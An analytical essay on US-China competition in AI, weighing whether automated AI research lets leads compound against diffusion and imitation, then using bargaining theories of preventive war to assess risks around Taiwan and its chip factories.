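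Rapid adoption has other drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also describes the competition as a marathon, but measures progress by the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a government that pushes officials to adopt AI before anyone has tested it properly could fall behind a slower rival. The Party might also halt adoption if layoffs or uncontrolled AI threatened its rule.

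The shortage of chips also limits everyday use of AI, and China has a far larger population to serve than the United States. Chinese companies have responded with more efficient designs. Chan describes models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and methods that sharply reduce the computing power and memory needed for long documents. But the companies publish many of these methods, so American companies can use them too. The shortage will matter more as people move from chatbots to AI agents, which may run for hours on one task.

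### If AI speeds up AI research

Everything so far depends on China keeping its models level with those of the United States. The opposing argument is that it won't be able to, because AI will increasingly improve AI. The laboratory with the best models would also have the best automated researchers, which would build still better models.

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one and automates enough of its work to double its rate of progress. In the six months the Chinese laboratory needs to reach the same point, the American one makes a year's progress at the old rate. If the Chinese laboratory then doubles its rate as well, it is still six months behind, but the capability gap is twice what it was. If it lacks the chips to do so, it falls further behind every month.

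Automated researchers need chips to run and more chips to test their ideas. The leader could also keep its best models private, leaving rivals less to copy. Very capable AI might write the software, design the robots and train the staff that adoption now requires, which would make China's experience with diffusion less valuable. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a leader in AI might then gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without acting aggressively towards anyone.

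The evidence that AI is speeding up research became much stronger in 2026. OpenAI published detailed figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

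Part of the improvement may reflect better choices about which tasks to hand over. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but they credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents begin to supply ideas as well as labour, the argument that an AI lead compounds becomes much stronger.

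An outside study also suggests that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. It also provides little evidence about research without clear answers.

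### Experiments, theft and imitation

Research also depends on experiments, and faster programming doesn't make a training run much shorter, so progress will probably be slower than the number of agents would suggest. But this limit wouldn't help China much, because the country with more chips can run more experiments.

Theft and imitation are better reasons to think leads will stay short. Chinese companies can learn from published methods, hire people who know what worked, and train on the answers of American models. Sometimes just knowing that an approach works is enough. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer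 or steal AGI technology if China builds it first, so it doesn't expect a Chinese lead to be safe either.

But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a thief who gets a new model once a year can fall behind a lab that improves its own model every week. Imitation has kept China within several months of the United States so far, though mostly in a period when people, not AI, did nearly all the research.

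### Both arguments in one model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, puts both arguments into one mathematical model. It follows a leader and a follower and asks whether the gaps between them shrink or grow. In the simplest version chips are plentiful, x is the gap in model quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale:

rate of change of x = λx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + σz

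If λ is negative, the gap in models fades as the follower copies the leader, and if λ is positive, the gap makes itself grow, as it would if AI sped up AI research. The gap in use fades at a rate set by σ, which is always negative here. β measures how much the models improve from wide use, for example through the data it provides, and ρ measures how much use increases when the models improve. When λ is negative, both gaps fade if λσ is greater than βρ and grow if it is smaller.

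For example, if λ and σ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, even though AI does not improve itself. In this way, wide use could turn rough parity in models into a lasting lead.

Sytsma simulated thousands of cases, and λ was positive in about 96 percent of those in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Because Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made it positive in five-eighths of all cases, the 96 percent is not the probability that automated research will decide the contest. The model also assumes that AI can replace any human worker and that nobody loses control of it.

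The remaining 4 percent are more relevant to China. In nearly all of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used the hardware to run more AI, and learned from that use. Wide use alone produced only two such outcomes. So even the slow route to dominance usually depends on hardware, where China is weakest. Its factories and power plants would help only if it could also make or buy enough chips.

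The model also gives a rough idea of how fast the gap could grow. Sytsma gets the highest value of λ by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lead after rivals have copied what they can. The gap in models then doubles in less than a year and a half. Using METR's 1.9 in place of four gives a doubling time of about four and a half years, and 1.4 gives about ten. METR measured something slightly different, and nobody knows whether a quarter is the right share. At these slower speeds, diffusion would have time to matter, but a further speed-up in research would leave it much less time.

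### What would tell the two arguments apart

The size of the capability gap is a better sign of whether American leads are compounding than the lag in months. If American laboratories keep automating research through 2027 and Chinese models stay about as close on broad tests such as Epoch's, imitation is keeping up. If the gap in points grows with each release, leads are compounding. Fable 5.2's recent record might be an early sign of a widening gap, but one model is too little evidence.

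If DeepSeek or Moonshot sped up as Anthropic has, using the chips they already have, that would suggest that automated research spreads the way other methods have. At the American laboratories, the important change would be agents that choose good experiments as well as run them.

The best evidence for diffusion would be rising productivity and profits at Chinese companies that adopt AI, since adoption alone proves little. Busy data centres and foreign users who pay for Chinese cloud services would also support it. A useful military test would be whether ordinary PLA units can use AI in exercises after losing their communications. If adoption passes 90 percent but productivity hardly changes, the central step in the argument for staying level will have failed, even if Chinese models are as good as America's.

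Beijing can observe its own factories and army fairly well, but it knows much less about research inside American companies. Even METR, which had better access than almost any outsider, could not publish most of its best evidence. Unless they have spies in the laboratories, Chinese planners have to judge the speed of American research mainly from released models and company statements. They could therefore mistake a temporary jump for the start of a runaway lead, or notice a real runaway lead only after it had begun.

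## When a changing balance gives a reason to fight or to wait

A Chinese planner who misreads the pace of American research could start a needless war or miss the best moment to act. Either mistake matters only if a shift in the balance of power gives a state a reason to fight, and political scientists disagree about which shifts do. Some think equal power is itself dangerous, while others think the danger comes when a strong state expects to become weaker. They developed these theories by studying armies, territory and industrial growth, so the theories apply to a lead in AI only if leaders expect that lead to change who would win a war.

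### Whether equality is dangerous

*The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981) argues that war is most likely when a dissatisfied country approaches equality with the dominant one. Diplomats had long assumed that equal power keeps the peace, because neither side can count on winning. In the book's power-transition theory, the dominant country leads an international order and shares the benefits mainly with its supporters. A country that becomes powerful later finds that others have already divided those benefits, and it can do little about this while it is much weaker. As it approaches equality, this challenger is the probable attacker, even though it is still the weaker of the two.

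The theory therefore has two conditions for war, parity and a rising country's dissatisfaction with the existing order. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war between them, which supporters of the theory explain by saying that the United States was fairly content with the order Britain had built. That is plausible but hard to test, because scholars usually judge how dissatisfied a country was when they already know whether it fought.

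Organski and Kugler judge a country's power by its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to direct resources to national purposes. By that standard, a Chinese model as good as the best American one would add little to China's power until it raised output or made the state more effective.

The theory also has trouble explaining when a challenger would fight. A challenger that expects to keep growing would have better odds if it waited until it was clearly ahead. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for the theory's main predictions. They concluded that hardly any state has ever dominated Europe or the world as the theory requires, and that power transitions are remarkably rare. If so, there are few cases from which to predict what China and the United States will do.

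Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin with a dominant military power, rather than a rising one, whose leaders believe it faces a deep and unavoidable decline. His best-known example is Germany in 1914, which had a formidable army but feared Russia's growth. On this view, a government in Beijing or Washington that expects its country to decline is more worrying than a confident Beijing approaching equality.

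### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree about the likely winner should both prefer a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a side with an 80 percent chance of winning. Splitting what is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 gives each side what it could expect from fighting, without the damage.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed how such a deal can fail when power is shifting. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise later, so its rival may prefer to fight while its odds of winning are still good.

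In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 a year, such as control of a disputed region. Each year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake for good. The rising state's chance of winning is q1 this year and q2 in every later year. The declining state values a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year, where δ is between 0 and 1. If it goes to war, it loses c once, measured in the same units as the yearly stake.

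If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − q1)/(1 − δ) − c

The first part is its chance of winning multiplied by 1/(1 − δ), the present value of the whole stake. If it waits a year, fighting will be worth only (1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − c, and the rising state will then concede exactly that much and no more. So the best peaceful offer is the entire stake this year, followed by the smaller amount:

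1 + δ[(1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − c]

War is worth more than this offer when

δq2 − q1 > (1 − δ)²c

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stake worth 10, and the rising state now has a 0.40 chance of winning. If that chance is about to reach 0.50, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.01c, so the declining state gains by fighting now only if war costs it less than 5. If the chance will reach only 0.44, the left side is negative, and the declining state does better by waiting even if war costs nothing, because holding the entire stake this year makes up for the small loss later. If war costs 4, the rising state's later chance of winning, q2, must exceed about 0.49 for the declining state to gain by fighting now.

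If the cost of war is 5 or more, no shift in power is large enough to make fighting now worthwhile. The declining state can get at least 1 without fighting, by taking the whole stake this year even if it gets nothing afterwards, while fighting now would be worth at most 6 − 5 = 1. (The formula holds only while q2 + (1 − δ)c is at most 1, because the rising state cannot demand more than the whole stake.) The damage from a nuclear war would outweigh the value of almost any disputed region, so the argument applies to two nuclear powers only if their leaders expect the fighting to stay limited or think their state's survival is at stake.

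The results are sensitive to δ. When δ is 0.99, the whole stake is worth 100, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 is enough to justify a war that costs 40. In this model, a government that cares more about the distant future has more reason to fight, so Beijing's long planning horizons are not reassuring.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. War can occur in the model without either side being greedy or mistaken, because both know the odds of winning, the losses a war would bring and each other's aims. China and the United States know much less than that about each other's AI.

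The assumption that war settles the dispute for good is also hard to accept here, because American AI laboratories would keep running even if China won a war over an island or a shipping lane. War would benefit China only if China could keep what it won despite a growing American lead, or if the war stopped that lead from growing, which might be the aim of an attack on AI facilities.

### Sudden shifts and slow ones

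A slow shift is easier to settle peacefully because the rising state can compensate the declining state year by year. Suppose again that δ is 0.9, that war does damage worth 4 to the declining state, and that the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.40 to 0.60. If this happens in one year, the best peaceful offer is worth 1 to the declining state and war is worth 2, so it fights. If it takes four years, at 0.05 a year, the rising state can offer enough of each year's stake to make up for that year's loss, and the declining state accepts every time.

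*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that war comes when power shifts more from one round of bargaining to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fraction d of the stake, and both states value the future almost as much as the present, war requires the rising state's chance of winning to jump by more than d/(1 − d). The jump would have to exceed 0.25 if war destroyed a fifth of the stake, and 1, which is impossible, if war destroyed half.

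The dispute about how AI adds to a country's power therefore also bears on the risk of war. If countries gain from AI mainly by spreading it through factories and armed forces over many years, each shift in the balance will probably be small enough to settle by negotiation. If automated research gave one country a runaway lead within months, diplomacy might be too slow. Even then, that country's armed forces would probably need time to put the new models to use.

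A lead that is sudden but temporary is also less dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that rivals may expect to catch up with the United States or to gain some other advantage. In the model, if the rival's chance jumps to 0.60 but returns to 0.40 within five years, the declining state does better by waiting, even if it gets nothing in the bad years. If the bad period lasts six years or more, it fights. A Chinese official who expected domestic chips to narrow the gap in the early 2030s would have a reason to wait through a few years of American superiority, but an official who expected the lead to keep growing would not.

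Powell finds the same logic in preemptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives that advantage to its rival and so suddenly loses power. Fearon calculates that no peaceful division is stable if the gain from attacking first, rather than being attacked, exceeds both sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a state would win 60 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent if its rival did. Peace would fail only if the two sides' combined costs were less than a fifth of the stake. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, and finds that even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason that way. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

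AI could create such advantages, or the appearance of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that cyberattacks could cripple one side before a confrontation without that side knowing. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so the two governments could draw different conclusions from the same evidence about who is ahead.

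### Four forecasts

Expectations matter more than the present gap in this theory, and Beijing and Washington need not have the same ones.

If Beijing expects China to catch up, it has a reason to wait, because each year should bring better odds and better terms. Huang Ping and Di Dongsheng, who expect a long contest over costs and markets, reason similarly. Organski and Kugler would be more worried, because they think a dissatisfied country becomes dangerous as it nears equality. Fearon suggests one possible motive for such a country to act early, to prove that it is stronger than others realise. The PLA might be tempted to do this if foreigners dismissed AI systems they had never seen in combat, though a public demonstration would be a far less damaging way to correct them.

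If Beijing expects the United States to pull away, China is the side with a reason to fight soon rather than wait. But Patell and Guest list three things a Chinese leader would need to believe before war looked sensible: that AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten China's survival. A leader who gave each belief an even chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three are true at one in eight. American promises of restraint could lower that figure, though they are hard to believe for the reason Fearon gives.

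Many influential people in China may not accept even the first belief. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China's capable spies and analysts to follow American AI closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. These doubts make Beijing less likely to panic early, but they could also delay its alarm until an American lead was large and obvious. The theory treats that kind of sudden change as the dangerous one.

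If Washington expects China to catch up, the United States is the side with a shrinking advantage. Some American institutions seem worried. In 2024, a commission advising Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The House committees' warning about China's cyber abilities in November 2026 also suggests concern. So far the United States has responded by spending more and restricting chips, which cost far less than war and may slow the shift in the balance that makes war tempting.

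If Washington expects to pull away, it can wait. President Trump has said that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. But a state with a large lead can become impatient when that lead is about to end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways AGI could lead to preventive war. It judges the probability low in absolute terms, but argues that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. An American government with such a monopoly would again expect China to catch up, and would have much more to lose.

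The risk depends on how the two governments' forecasts combine:

| | Beijing expects China to catch up | Beijing expects the United States to pull away |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington expects China to catch up** | Washington is impatient | Both are impatient |
| **Washington expects the United States to pull away** | Neither is impatient | Beijing is impatient |

Both governments could think at the same time that time is running out, because two public indexes show different trends. If those trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on one index, which could worry American officials, and never catch up on the other, which could worry Chinese officials. Officials in Washington may also overestimate China's AI, as some Chinese experts once overestimated America's.

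If each government expects its position relative to the other to improve, neither has a reason to hurry into war. They might still find it hard to reach agreements, since each would expect better terms later.

If both governments agree that one is gaining, the gaining side has a reason to reassure the other. In Fearon's model, a rising state can even benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. European governments once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals take compensation elsewhere. AI is harder to share than land, because a government cannot take back a model or research method once it has handed it over.

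### Whether Beijing thinks time is on its side

In 2002 Jiang Zemin told the Chinese Communist Party's congress that the first two decades of the century would be an important "period of strategic opportunity". He meant that the world was calm enough for China to concentrate on its economy. The phrase was an argument for patience, which is nearly the opposite of a window for attack.

Xi was more confident in January 2021, when he told senior officials that "time and momentum" were on China's side. Chinese commentators were then writing freely that the East was rising and the West declining. By the Party congress of October 2022, Xi was describing a period of opportunities, risks and challenges, with growing uncertainty. He was less optimistic, but still far from telling officials that China's best years were over.

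In any case, Xi would have been unlikely to tell them that time favoured the other side, because that would be admitting failure. CICIR's use of Mao's term "strategic stalemate" in May 2026 also suggests patience more than alarm.

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think the confidence is misplaced and that this makes China more dangerous. Brands wrote about the danger of falling powers in The American Interest (2018), and the two developed the argument in their book *Danger Zone* (2022). They describe China as a peaking power, one that has risen fast and still has great ambitions but now faces slower growth, an ageing population and suspicious neighbours. Such a country may be strong enough to change the order around it but no longer expect to do so peacefully through further growth. They compare China to Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, and expect the 2020s to be the most dangerous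 decade.

Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that China had not reached its peak and that Beijing did not think it had. The second point is the stronger objection, because a peak in relative power will not make leaders rush to war unless they believe it has happened. The Soviet Union also fits Brands and Beckley's argument poorly. By the 1980s its leaders knew that its economy was in serious trouble, and they chose reform at home and concessions abroad. This one case shows that a declining power can choose retreat, though it does not refute their argument.

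AI makes the argument about a Chinese peak harder to settle. If Chinese leaders expect robots and AI agents to replace retiring workers and revive productivity, they may see today's slow growth as temporary and have a reason to wait for the benefits. If they come to think that AI will add more to American power than to their own, they could expect China to decline relative to the United States even while its economy grows. Outsiders would also find such a decline harder to predict than ageing, which statisticians can forecast decades ahead.

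### How often states act on such windows

Richard Ned Lebow asked in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) whether states go to war to exploit a temporary advantage. His later historical work suggests that they seldom do. According to Washington Monthly's (2016) summary of his book *Why Nations Fight*, dominant powers have tried to bring rising ones into international society, and rising powers such as Prussia, Japan and the United States wanted to join the great powers rather than attack the leading one. Lebow traces far more wars to the pursuit of standing than to fear about security.

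The magazine's claim that dominant and great powers have "invariably" behaved this way is too strong. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. The 1904 war also shows how a closing window can combine with misjudgement. Fearon recounts that Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance of winning, but only if they attacked immediately. Russian leaders, who knew less about the Japanese army, thought Japan would not dare attack and refused to compromise.

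Other windows of opportunity passed without a war. In 1905 Russia was weak after its defeat by Japan, which gave Germany an unusually good chance to fight France without facing a strong Russian army, but Germany did not attack. After 1945, some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had usable nuclear weapons. According to The American Interest, even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for preventive war. The United States did not attack. Once the Soviets had stronger nuclear forces, however, Khrushchev took serious risks over Berlin and Cuba. A rising power can therefore become bolder as it approaches equality without wanting a major war.

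Historians disagree about how common preventive wars are. A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one, while Lebow finds that security was a much less common motive. Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Leaders who want a war for prestige have good reason to say they are acting before it is too late, so a historian who takes them at their word will find many preventive wars. A historian who looks only at wars will also miss every case in which a state had an opportunity to attack but chose not to.

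Time pressure has influenced some decisions. Paul argues in *Time Pressure and War Initiation* that President George H. W. Bush attacked Iraq in January 1991 partly because he and his advisers expected their position to weaken if they waited. The case supports the idea that a deadline can affect when a government fights. But it is poor evidence that a deadline would make a government attack a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the coalition against it.

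Fearon's reading of 1914 may be the most useful guide to how AI could affect the risk of war. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that had begun for other reasons. Similarly, a Chinese or American government that thought it was losing the AI contest might be less willing to step back during a confrontation over Taiwan, even if it would never have started a war over AI alone.

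Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war simply to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. Fearon doubts that AI would overturn the nuclear balance. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argued that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system's attempts to find submarines or build a perfect missile defence. If he is right, the country that falls behind in AI could still destroy its rival, so it would have much less reason to fear the peace that follows.

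Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND work on preventive attack that the danger of war grows if leaders become convinced that AI will transform the balance of power. Experts who warn governments about powerful AI may therefore help create the impatience they fear. Keeping leaders ignorant is also dangerous, because they would have less time to prepare and might learn the truth from a rival's sudden success.

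## Whether Chinese chip independence makes a war over Taiwan more likely

Taiwan is probably where fear of losing ground in AI would do most to turn a dispute into a war. China claims the island, which has governed itself since 1949, and has never given up the option of taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons without promising to defend it. Taiwan is also home to TSMC, which makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*

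The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for these chips deters an attack on Taiwan. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, explains that Taiwan's leaders sometimes say the shield influences both China and the United States. They argue that China would not attack because a war would cut off its chips, and that the United States would defend the island to protect its own supply. If China no longer needed TSMC, it would have one less reason not to attack, but the United States would still have this reason to defend Taiwan.

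### How much the chips could matter

A simple sum gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose unification is worth 100 to Beijing. Losing Taiwan's chips would cost it 15, and the other costs of a war, such as deaths, sanctions and lost trade, would come to 60. China pays these costs whether it wins or loses, and a failed war brings it nothing. Force is then worthwhile only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

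100p > 60 + 15

So China would need a better than 75 percent chance of winning to justify going to war. If it could do without Taiwan's chips, 60 percent would be enough, and a government that rated its chances at 70 percent would no longer have a reason to avoid war.

But suppose export controls have already cut China off from most of these chips, so that losing the rest would add only 3 to its losses from a war. The threshold is then 63 percent, and full independence lowers it only to 60. Nobody knows the real values, and Xi Jinping presumably doesn't reason this way. Still, the effect of independence is limited by how much China still has to lose.

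### What China still has to lose

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have been weakening Taiwan's "silicon shield", because China has less reason to protect a supply it can't buy. The controls still had a large gap in August 2025, when the paper was written, because TSMC could manufacture certain Chinese designs if it checked that their computing power fell below the American limits. Some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

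New American rules closed that route on 19 November. Under them, advanced chips for the affected Chinese customers are presumed to need an export licence, whatever TSMC finds when it checks the design. TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a licence. Chinese designers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but without the high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging that powerful AI processors need.

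In June, Taiwan's government was considering its own limits on AI chip sales to China as part of trade talks with Washington. Exporting such chips to China without authorisation was not then a crime under Taiwanese law, and leaders in Taipei were uneasy about restricting the industry behind the island's stock market boom, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Anyone in Taipei who believes in the silicon shield has another reason for unease, because a ban would leave China with less to lose from a war.

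A loss of 3 therefore looks reasonable for AI chips after November 2026, but it is probably too low for chips in general. Cars, appliances and industrial machines use older chips that TSMC may still sell to China. Even Huawei has not entirely stopped using Taiwanese parts. World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* says that the Canadian consultancy TechInsights took apart some of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and reported finding components from TSMC. Those parts may be old stock, which Huawei will need to replace when it runs out.

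China also depends on the companies that supply chip factories. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that this network deters war better than TSMC does alone. The Netherlands supplies lithography machines, Germany their optics, Japan specialty chemicals, and the United States most of the design software. China's SMIC relies on many of the same countries. Even if China ordered nothing from TSMC, an invasion could leave its own factories short of parts and chemicals. That loss is part of the 60 in the sum, and independence from TSMC alone would not reduce it.

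However, trade has often failed to prevent war. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that Russia invaded Ukraine despite its trade with Europe and then found other buyers for its energy. They also cite Dale Copeland, who argues that trade encourages peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If Beijing expects Washington to keep tightening the rules, it will give less weight to future supplies, because it may lose them even without a war. The controls can therefore weaken the shield before China has replaced any foreign machines.

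### The proposal to leave foreign foundries

Beijing has itself considered stopping TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese designers. On 21 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry had sought companies' views on stopping foreign chipmakers from producing advanced chips to Chinese designs. Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026) names TSMC among the manufacturers and Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance among the designers. Regulators had not made a decision, but were considering adding the measure to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all.

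The ministry published a draft of the revised catalogue on 16 October. It would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of design technology for AI chips with 2.5- or 3-dimensional structures, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These chips combine several pieces of silicon in one package, either side by side or stacked. The published descriptions of the draft do not mention a ban on foreign foundries. But a foundry needs detailed files from the designer to make a chip, so a licence requirement could have a similar effect if officials interpreted it broadly. The public could comment until 15 November, with final rules to follow, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

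Four days after the comment period ended, Washington itself blocked most of these orders. If Beijing now adopts the July proposal, it will mainly forbid orders that American rules already block. Adopting it would also make it harder for Chinese companies to return to TSMC if Washington later relaxed those rules.

The proposal is weak evidence for or against a war over Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations takes it as evidence that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its factories, because a government that planned to seize them would be unlikely to make its companies less reliant on them. That is persuasive up to a point, but a government preparing for war would also want its companies to stop relying on factories that the war might destroy, and so would a government that had no plans for war and only wanted more orders for SMIC. The reported consultations were about keeping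 Chinese technology and start-ups out of Western hands, which makes a commercial or technological motive more likely than a military one.

### Why capturing the factories would gain China little

Some Americans have worried more about China taking over TSMC than about China no longer needing it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan. A Chinese economist gave this fear some support in 2022 by saying that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. McCallion quotes both and thinks the worry is misplaced.

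McCallion calls TSMC's factories a "hollow prize", and Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said "nobody can control TSMC by force". If China seized the factories, it could not run them for long without foreign help. ASML's machines need spare parts and regular service, and American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply other equipment that China can't replace. Many engineers would flee or refuse to cooperate, and fighting could ruin the delicate equipment. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

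This argument depends on China's present weakness in tools and materials. Pham and Scholten accept that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a strong reason to take it. If China made its own lithography machines and chemicals, it might be better able to restart captured factories. But it would also need those factories less, and their ASML machines would still require ASML's parts. So Chinese progress is unlikely to make seizing TSMC much more attractive.

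China could still hurt the United States without running the factories, because American companies would also lose most of their supply if the factories stopped. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal argued that threatening to destroy the factories in a war would deter China, and Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, later supported the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* replies that the United States could make the factories useless simply by withholding support, and that Beijing would not give up its claim to Taiwan just because the island had become poorer. Destroying the factories would also help Beijing if its aim were to slow American AI.

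### America's greater dependence

Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, including many that do not make chips. AMD's competing system also depends on companies there. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but it gets most of its new chips from Taiwan, which is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

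Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China might attack Taiwan partly to cut off America's supply of chips if Chinese leaders came to believe that America was about to gain a lasting advantage from AI. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* adds that America will be especially exposed if China stops depending on Taiwan's factories much sooner than the United States does, since a disruption would then mainly hurt American companies. Chinese independence may therefore matter more because it leaves America with most of the damage than because it reduces China's losses.

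Suppose slowing American AI is worth 10 to Beijing. It would get this benefit whether it won or lost, because the factories would probably stop either way. With controls in place, this benefit lowers the threshold from 63 to 53 percent, a larger change than the 3 points from Chinese independence.

But the same dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to fight. Suppose China has a 70 percent chance of success if the United States stays out and a 40 percent chance if it intervenes. If Beijing puts the likelihood of intervention at 50 percent, its overall chance of success is 55 percent, just above the new threshold. If America's need for chips raises that likelihood to 70 percent, China's chance drops to 49 percent and an attack is no longer worthwhile. The effect of American dependence on the risk of war therefore depends mostly on what Beijing expects Washington to do.

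McCallion doubts that Washington should fight for chips, because a war with China would be far worse than losing the supply. An American president might agree, and Beijing might expect that. Taiwan would then remain a target without the extra protection its chips are supposed to provide. The chips could also give Taiwan false confidence, and McCallion thinks the belief that they protect the island has probably contributed to its low defence spending.

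The benefit to China of stopping the factories may also be smaller than it seems, because existing American data centres would keep running. By the figures Pham and Scholten cite, the United States has about five times as much high-end AI computing power as China. If America received no new chips, while China's annual output started at 4 percent of what America would otherwise have added that year and then doubled every year, China would still need almost four years to catch up. It could take longer, because war would probably disrupt Chinese chipmaking, and the United States could still get some chips from Samsung, Intel and TSMC's factory in Arizona. A Chinese leader who feared a runaway American lead might be content just to stop it growing, but doing so would require a major war.

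### Beijing's political aims

Most of these writers agree chips are not Beijing's main reason for wanting Taiwan. The Party's claim is older than the semiconductor industry, and Hsiao notes that Xi has tied his legacy to unification. *Threatening to Destroy TSMC* argues that China would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Even Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who worry most about AI as a motive, expect political considerations to come first.

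These writers are right about the motive, but the motive alone does not explain the timing. China has wanted Taiwan since 1949 and has not invaded, so the likely harm to China and the chances of success must have influenced it. Chips could still affect a decision that was already close. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that they make using force more harmful to China, but probably would not stop Beijing if unification seemed about to become impossible. It predicts that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence.

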